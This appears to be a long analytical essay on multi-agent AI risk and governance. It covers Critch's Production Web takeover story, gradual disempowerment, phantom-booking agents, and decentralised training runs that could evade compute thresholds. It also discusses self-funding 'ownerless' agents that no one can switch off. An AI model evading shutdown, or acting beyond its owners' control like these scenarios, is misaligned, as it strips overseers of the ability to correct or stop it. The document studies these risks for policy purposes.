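In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about a world of many agents. He builds on another of Ronald Coase's ideas, that if bargaining were cheap, people who suffered from somebody's activity could negotiate with that person directly, without a central authority. Bargaining is usually too expensive when thousands of people are involved, but agents could do it for them.

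Economists argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. In a programme plan for the British research funder ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that faithfully represent people and can negotiate and verify what others do.

Easy bargaining would help owners keep the safety check. If everyone is skipping it, any two owners can gain 1 each by agreeing to keep it, and an agreement among all five would gain each of them 7. But one owner could stay out while the other four keep their checks, and get +1 instead of 0. The other four could respond by keeping theirs only if everyone does, so the holdout would get 0 by joining and −7 by refusing.

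For that threat to work, every agent must be able to confirm that the others run the check, and the holdout must believe that the four would abandon a deal that still benefits them. Software agents may be better at this than people because they could let one another inspect their code. Hammond and colleagues say that most work on such methods is still theoretical.

A commenter on the Cosmos Institute's blog, which published Krier's essay, feared an arms race in which everybody's agent got better at haggling, perhaps with no net benefit. Krier had accepted that agents shift some costs onto things like computing and privacy, but thought this objection "underestimates the scale of reduction".

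Even free bargaining can fail when the parties have private information. Suppose a seller's agent can supply data at a cost of 2. The data is worth either 10 or 4 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. If the agent asks for 10, it sells half the time and makes 4 on average. If it asks for 4, it always sells but makes only 2. So it asks for 10, and half the time a deal that would have benefited both sides does not happen. A more intelligent agent with the same information would ask for the same price.

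Agents also bargain only for the people they represent. In Project Deal, people with a weaker agent got worse prices and did not seem to notice. People with no agent could be harmed by the agreements that other people's agents make.

### Critch's multipolar failure

In a 2014 essay, *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked who perpetuates a system that everybody hates. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea into a story about extinction. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls it the Production Web:

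1. Companies adopt software that can manage their staff and business. Those that do not adopt it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, too quickly for banks and regulators to follow.
3. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm.
4. The companies' factories become essential to daily life and too well defended for anyone to shut down.
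5. Production gradually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, with banks automating to keep up, and with blockchain organisations in place of companies. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that does not depend on which participant carries out which step. If one member of a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, correcting or closing one AI company would not stop the Production Web, because the pressure to produce would remain. Critch therefore wants researchers to work on reducing that pressure as well as on making each AI safe.

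A reader who otherwise praised the post objected that the stories assume businesses always make the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes rebel.

Critch's story also depends on the AIs serving their owners badly. A loyal AI would warn its owners that they were on course to die, and the owners could appeal to governments, which have restricted companies for much less. A few countries hold most of the world's computing power, so their governments would not need everybody's agreement. Critch's ending is more plausible if owners hand over control in steps too small to cause alarm, or if nobody can take it back by the time the danger is obvious.

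### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently without a sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Each replacement follows ordinary incentives, so there may never be an obvious moment to object.

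A single AI owner could also replace its workers, but competition makes this harder to stop, since a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing it would take international coordination and extensive regulation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A recession, a serious accident or a political backlash could interrupt both. People can also vote and strike, but they would have to do so while institutions still depend on them.

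### AIs that ignore how others will respond

Trying to do as well as possible on one's own can be self-defeating when others react. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Booking agents have learned to make phantom reservations to secure more seats for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and pricing programs treat the reservations as real demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get a meal, though every agent has done what its owner asked.

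The problem comes from how developers train AI. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the chance of moving from situation s to situation s′ after action a is a fixed quantity:

P(s′ | s, a)

Once an AI is in use, other people and programs respond to its policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions. The chance then depends on the policy:

P_π(s′ | s, a)

Trivedi and colleagues use the term "train-test-deploy gap" for the resulting difference between performance on past data and performance in use. The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour, and the sooner the pattern disappears.

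For example, a restaurant with 100 tables that expects a fifth of its bookings to go unused can accept 125 bookings. If phantom bookings raise that share to half, it can accept 200. An agent that learned from old data that a booking guarantees a table will then be wrong on any evening when more than half of the bookings are real.

Trivedi and colleagues conclude that making AI more capable will not by itself make it cooperative. They define cooperation as the process through which a society settles on good stable arrangements instead of bad ones. Their extreme case is an AI that can predict everything except the response to its deployment. This assumes the weakness they want to demonstrate, since an AI that capable could presumably learn much about how others respond, as people in business do. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of current training, which mostly tests models against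 benchmarks that do not react to them.

It also applies to a single AI. In another of their examples, radiologists who rely on an AI lose the ability to catch its mistakes, which could happen even if there were only one AI in the world. Adaptation is not always harmful. For example, restaurants could charge a deposit to make phantom bookings expensive. But AI systems can change their behaviour in days, while laws and customs often take years to change.

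### A model in which humans stop buying from superintelligence

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models trade between unequal agents. Each agent divides its money in fixed proportions between buying from others and doing its own work, in which case it keeps the money. Agents care only about their average benefit per round over the very long run.

With two agents, let p be the fraction of its money that A spends with B each round, and q the fraction that B spends with A. Let a be the benefit A gets per dollar from its own work, and b the benefit per dollar from B's. In the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, so

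A's benefit = q/(p + q) × [p × b + (1 − p) × a]

Suppose that a is 1 and b is 1.5, and that B is in the same position. If each spends everything with the other, each holds half the money and gets 0.75. If A alone stops buying, it eventually holds all the money and gets 1. B has the same temptation, so trade stops. If they began with half the money each, they now get 0.5. In general, buying more benefits A only if

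(b − a) × q > a

Since q cannot be more than 1, neither agent will buy unless it values the other's work at least twice as much as its own.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. An AI would do better to do the work itself and keep the money than to buy from a human, so the AIs buy nothing from humans. A human who buys from the AIs therefore never gets the money back, and one who spent 10% of their remaining money this way each round would have 0.5% left after 50 rounds. The humans do best by trading with each other, and gain nothing from the superintelligence.

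The result depends heavily on several assumptions:

- The benefit per dollar never changes. In a real market, people who could not sell their work would lower their prices. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 20 chairs in an hour, and a person can produce 1 report or 2 chairs. A chair costs the AI 5 reports and the person half a report, so both gain if they exchange a chair for 2 reports.
- Only the long run counts. A sick person would buy a cure today even if it meant having less money in ten years.
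- An agent without money gets nothing, even from its own work, whereas a person without money could still grow food.
- The AIs keep everything they earn. In reality an AI company pays wages, taxes and dividends, which return money to people.

The exchange of chairs for reports is an example of comparative advantage, which explains why a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one. But it does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. If dealing with a slow human used up more than the 3 reports' worth of work that the trade saved, the AI would not trade.

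The last assumption may matter most. People gain in the long run by buying from an AI only if b/a > 1 + 1/q, where q is now the fraction of the AIs' money that returns to people each round. If 5% returns, the AI's work must be more than 21 times as valuable as their own, but if 50% returns, it need only be more than three times as valuable. Cai and colleagues plan to add discounting of future benefits, a growing money supply and different types of product. For now, their model is better evidence about what happens when an AI economy returns nothing to people than about whether superintelligence would be useful.

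### Property rights in a world of many AIs

Whether money returns to people depends largely on who owns the AIs and who enforces that ownership. Under a singleton, people would own only what it let them keep. Several competing AIs would have a reason to maintain laws and property rights that protect them from one another, and people might benefit from the same laws.

If those rights were secure, people would not have to compete as hard as the machines. Suppose people spend 5% of their investment income on living expenses and reinvest the rest, while AI-run companies reinvest all of theirs at the same rate of return. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, people's share of it would have fallen by only about 37%, and their wealth would have grown more than 6,000-fold. Their share would shrink slowly because they would divert so little of their income from growth.

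However, the AIs might respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. European colonial powers often fought each other, but they also recognised each other's claims to land they had taken from the people living there. In the blockchain version of the Production Web, three groups of automated factories avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. The people who live there have no say, so for them the result would be much like living under a singleton.

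A balance of power has the same limitation. If the strongest AI tried to take over, the others could unite against it, which might prevent a singleton for a long time. But this would protect people only if the allied AIs needed them or had values that included them.

### What institutions can change

A government could change the incentives with fines. In the safety check example, each of the five owners gains only 1 by skipping the check, so a fine of more than 1 would be enough to stop them if every skipper were caught. If inspectors caught only one in four, the fine would have to be more than 4.

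Detecting violations is likely to be harder than setting penalties. *Institutional AI* cites work on adapting remedies for human cartels, such as audits, sanctions and leniency for members who confess. Investigators have to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and they may be unable to tell which agent caused the harm. An agent can also change its identity. Leniency relies on cartel members distrusting one another, so it may not work well on copies of one model.

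Institutions can fail too. The Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) treats failures in governing agents separately from failures in how agents interact. Among the settings it considers, one strictly limits what agents may do, and another lets general-purpose agents take part in governance with several centres of authority. The second might keep up better with fast-moving agents, but it would give them influence over their own rules. Kulveit and colleagues' worry also applies here, because a government that relied on AI for revenue and enforcement would have less need to listen to its citizens.

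Tomašev and colleagues recognised the related danger that somebody might capture the safeguards in their four-layer scheme. An authority able to inspect and fine every AI owner in the world would come close to Bostrom's singleton, though it could be democratic.

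## Who can stop a network or an agent that has no owner

Officials can restrain an AI through fines and inspections only if it has an owner they can find. Some developers want networks and agents with nobody in charge, so that no company or government can switch them off. That would also make it hard for a court or regulator to stop a system that did harm.

A model trained across many sites can still have an owner that regulators can deal with, as when a company links its own data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, contrast this with a community that trains a model on its members' machines without a central coordinator. They found that no training system was fully decentralised in this way by mid-2025, though some developers were aiming for it.

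### Finding a training run

Many proposals to regulate AI focus on computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) gives the usual reasons: governments can detect and measure computing power, suppliers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the chips. The paper describes a way to train models on consumer hardware and presents it as a direct attack on this bottleneck.

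The largest training runs are still easy to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points out that frontier data centres are too big to hide from satellites or anyone monitoring the power grid. Splitting a run among several sites changes little, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer for its 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, and governments can track their chip purchases. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts.

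Smaller runs are much harder to see from outside. Covenant-72B had about 17 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. By Rahman's figures for that generation of chips, this was about as much computing power as 310 H100s, an older Nvidia processor that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so the run used about one fifty-thousandth of it.

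But Covenant operated openly. A permissionless run has to recruit strangers, so it can hardly be secret. Secrecy is a bigger worry when a single company or state spreads a run over sites it controls. Regulators would probably know about a run on an open network but struggle to stop it.

### Computing thresholds

Several laws use the computing power used to train a model to decide whether it needs oversight. Rahman puts the figure for Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table compares that figure with the thresholds in two laws and in an international agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025.

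| Rule | Threshold, operations | Covenant-72B compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: safety evaluations and adversarial testing | 10²⁵ | about 1/20 |
| California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports | 10²⁶ | about 1/200 |
| Proposed agreement: ban on training | 10²⁴ | about 1/2 |
| Proposed agreement: monitoring | 10²² | 48 times |

The proposed agreement would also make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each Covenant participant had the equivalent of about 18 H100s, so all of them would have had to register.

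If the largest open training runs had kept growing 20-fold a year, they would pass the EU threshold around March 2027 and California's around the end of that year. They are behind that schedule because growth appears to have stalled after Covenant-72B.

Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined and well-funded developer could exceed all of these thresholds without using any site large enough to require registration, though this would cost more than training in one data centre. The results for the largest simulated runs are uncertain because the main efficiency estimates come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters.

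Better algorithms also weaken the compute thresholds. Kaplan's figures imply that a limit of 10²⁶ operations per model would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, even though Anthropic trained them itself and had no need to disguise anything.

Threshold rules also depend on a model having a developer. Covenant AI chose the design and the training text, so a regulator could have told it to run safety evaluations. If 70 strangers trained a model without such a company, the model might count as risky under the law without anyone having a legal duty to test it.

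### Stopping a run and recalling a model

Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralised training could make a dangerous system harder to shut down. In a true peer-to-peer network, machines coordinate directly with one another, so there is no central server to seize. If some go offline, the others reorganise and continue.

Stopping a training run does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Covenant released its finished model and several intermediate versions under a licence that lets anyone use them. Kryś and colleagues argue that governments still have some control over open models, since running one for many users takes specialised chips that are usually in large clusters. That is a weaker constraint on someone who only wants a private copy, because Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits in the memory of two H100s.

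Networks that run a model across many untrusted machines would loosen this control further, because they can split a single request between countries. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI models in use, acknowledges that its technical checks do not cover such cases and relies instead on controlling the chips. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls to remain useful, because the new training methods reduce communication between chips but not the amount of computing needed.

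Rahman rates several ways of catching a hidden run. These are judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

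A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the signal covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Whistleblowing works better against a run spread across hundreds of sites than against one in a single building, because the dispersed run needs more staff, any of whom could report it.

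Chips already in use do not have the location system, and many cannot be fitted with it later. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the strongest sceptical position on this kind of regulation is that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

### Agents that pay their own way

An agent might also keep running after its owner loses control of it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives that name to AI systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources on their own. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes how one might operate. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip, and generates its private key there, so nobody else, including the person who deployed it, can read the key or sign for the agent's account. The agent earns money by trading or selling analysis, and uses it to pay for model calls,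 computing and storage. Its owner sets the goal and normally takes the profit.

Suppose the owner dies and nobody else knows about the agent. If the agent has $1,000, earns $6 a day and spends $10 a day, it will run out of money in 250 days. If it earns at least $10 a day, it could continue indefinitely.

Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, is a live example of much of this. Its agents have their own accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves, and create successors. Some lines survived, and others died out when they could not cover their costs.

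*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that, contrary to a common claim, a cryptocurrency account does not make an agent autonomous. The account lets the agent make payments without human approval, but whoever operates its servers can still shut them down. A sealed chip hides the agent's data from the machine's owner, but the owner can still unplug the machine.

An agent is harder to stop if it uses a downloadable model and can pay another host to run a copy. Authorities would then have to persuade every willing host to refuse it, or cut off its income.

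### Who would be liable

US law does not recognise an AI as a legal person. Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains that an agent can approve a payment or enter a transaction, but cannot own property or be sued. Courts have to attribute everything it does to a person or a company, even if neither its user nor its developer foresaw the action.

Under the law, somebody should be liable for what an ownerless agent does, but several people could deny responsibility. The person who deployed it might say that they no longer control it. The developer might say that thousands of people use the same code for harmless purposes, and the host might say that the sealed chip hid what the agent was doing. If the deployer was anonymous or died without leaving much money, a victim could win in court and still collect nothing.

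Regulators have so far concentrated on agents that work for identifiable people. On October 30, 2026, the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. It covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together as people use them more. That approach seems reasonable when a known company supplies the agent to a living customer. It helps less when there is neither, because existing law needs someone to hold responsible.

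The market that Tomašev and colleagues proposed would tie every agent to a verified legal owner. It could exclude ownerless agents but could not stop them from trading elsewhere.

### The control points that remain

The systems that exist in 2026 still depend on people and companies that could be ordered to stop. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through accounts with Cloudflare, a US company. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to avoid connecting participants directly to one another. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, training would have stopped until the participants found another storage service. The validator that selected each round's updates could also have excluded any participant.

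A foundation still controls Bittensor's ledger. According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, only approved nodes can write blocks, and a block becomes final when more than two-thirds of their voting weight agrees. Holding TAO or running an ordinary node does not qualify anyone to write blocks. Blockworks lists the Rao Foundation as the operator of the approved nodes as of October 2026.

The Triumvirate, the holders of Bittensor's three keys, can pause or upgrade the chain. Any two of the three can also change the list of approved nodes, and so in effect decide who writes the record. Bittensor plans within about a year to let holders of staked tokens choose the nodes, but has not set a date.

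| Control point | Who could act | What they could do | How others might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for training updates | Cloudflare | Close the accounts | Move to another service |
| Selection of updates | The validator | Exclude participants | Start a separate run |
| Bittensor's blocks | The Rao Foundation | Leave out transactions | Restart the open-source code with other nodes |
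| Bittensor's privileged keys | Two of three keyholders | Pause or change the chain | Same as above |
| Trading in TAO | Exchanges and custodians | Refuse to trade or hold it | Trade directly |
| Processors | Chip owners and cloud companies | Refuse to rent them out | Rent in another country |

All of these controls can be evaded, but doing so takes time or money. Exchanges matter because miners have to sell tokens to pay for electricity and hardware. Conventional finance is also becoming more involved in Bittensor. According to CoinGape, the fund that Grayscale plans to list would keep its TAO with BitGo Bank & Trust and Coinbase, which have to obey US authorities.

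### The price of removing them

Every control point gives authorities somewhere to intervene but also undermines the claim that the network is decentralised. Suppose a court wanted Bittensor to cut off a subnet that was producing illegal material. At present, the court could order the Opentensor Foundation to have its keyholders cut it off. Under the planned voting system, an appointed proposer would have to submit the change and the reviewers could block it, so a court might need the cooperation of people in several countries. The new system would therefore address Covenant AI's complaint about one man's control, but it would also make the subnet harder to stop.

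Steeves accepts that Bittensor is not yet as decentralised as Bitcoin. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he argues that decentralising too early locks in mediocrity, and points out that Bitcoin's creator controlled it for its first two and a half years. Bittensor has already taken about twice as long, and would be more than six years old if it decentralised by its target of December 2027.

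Supporters consider it a safeguard that nobody can stop an open network. According to Blockworks, Bittensor argues that a handful of corporations, and increasingly the governments behind them, build the models everyone relies on, and that those models inherit their makers' values and interests. Kryś and colleagues say that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. They add that owners of private data could help train a model without handing the data over or sending it across borders.

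The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows that a government can cut off a model overnight, so it is reasonable to worry about this. But a government that can give orders to Anthropic can also give them to Cloudflare, Coinbase and American cloud companies. Bittensor would offer limited protection as long as it relied on such companies. If it stopped relying on them, both justified and abusive orders would be harder to enforce.

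How much this matters depends on what the network can do. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do without it. If it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve, they think governments may not need to intervene. Covenant-72B probably adds very little risk, because people can already download much better models. For the same reason, it offers little protection against a company or government that controls the best models.

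Rahman describes a proposal for chips that stop working unless an authority periodically renews their licence. If every AI chip worked this way, the authority could shut down an ownerless network without finding the people behind it. It could also disable the chips of any laboratory, company or country that displeased it, which is the kind of power that supporters of decentralised AI want to prevent.
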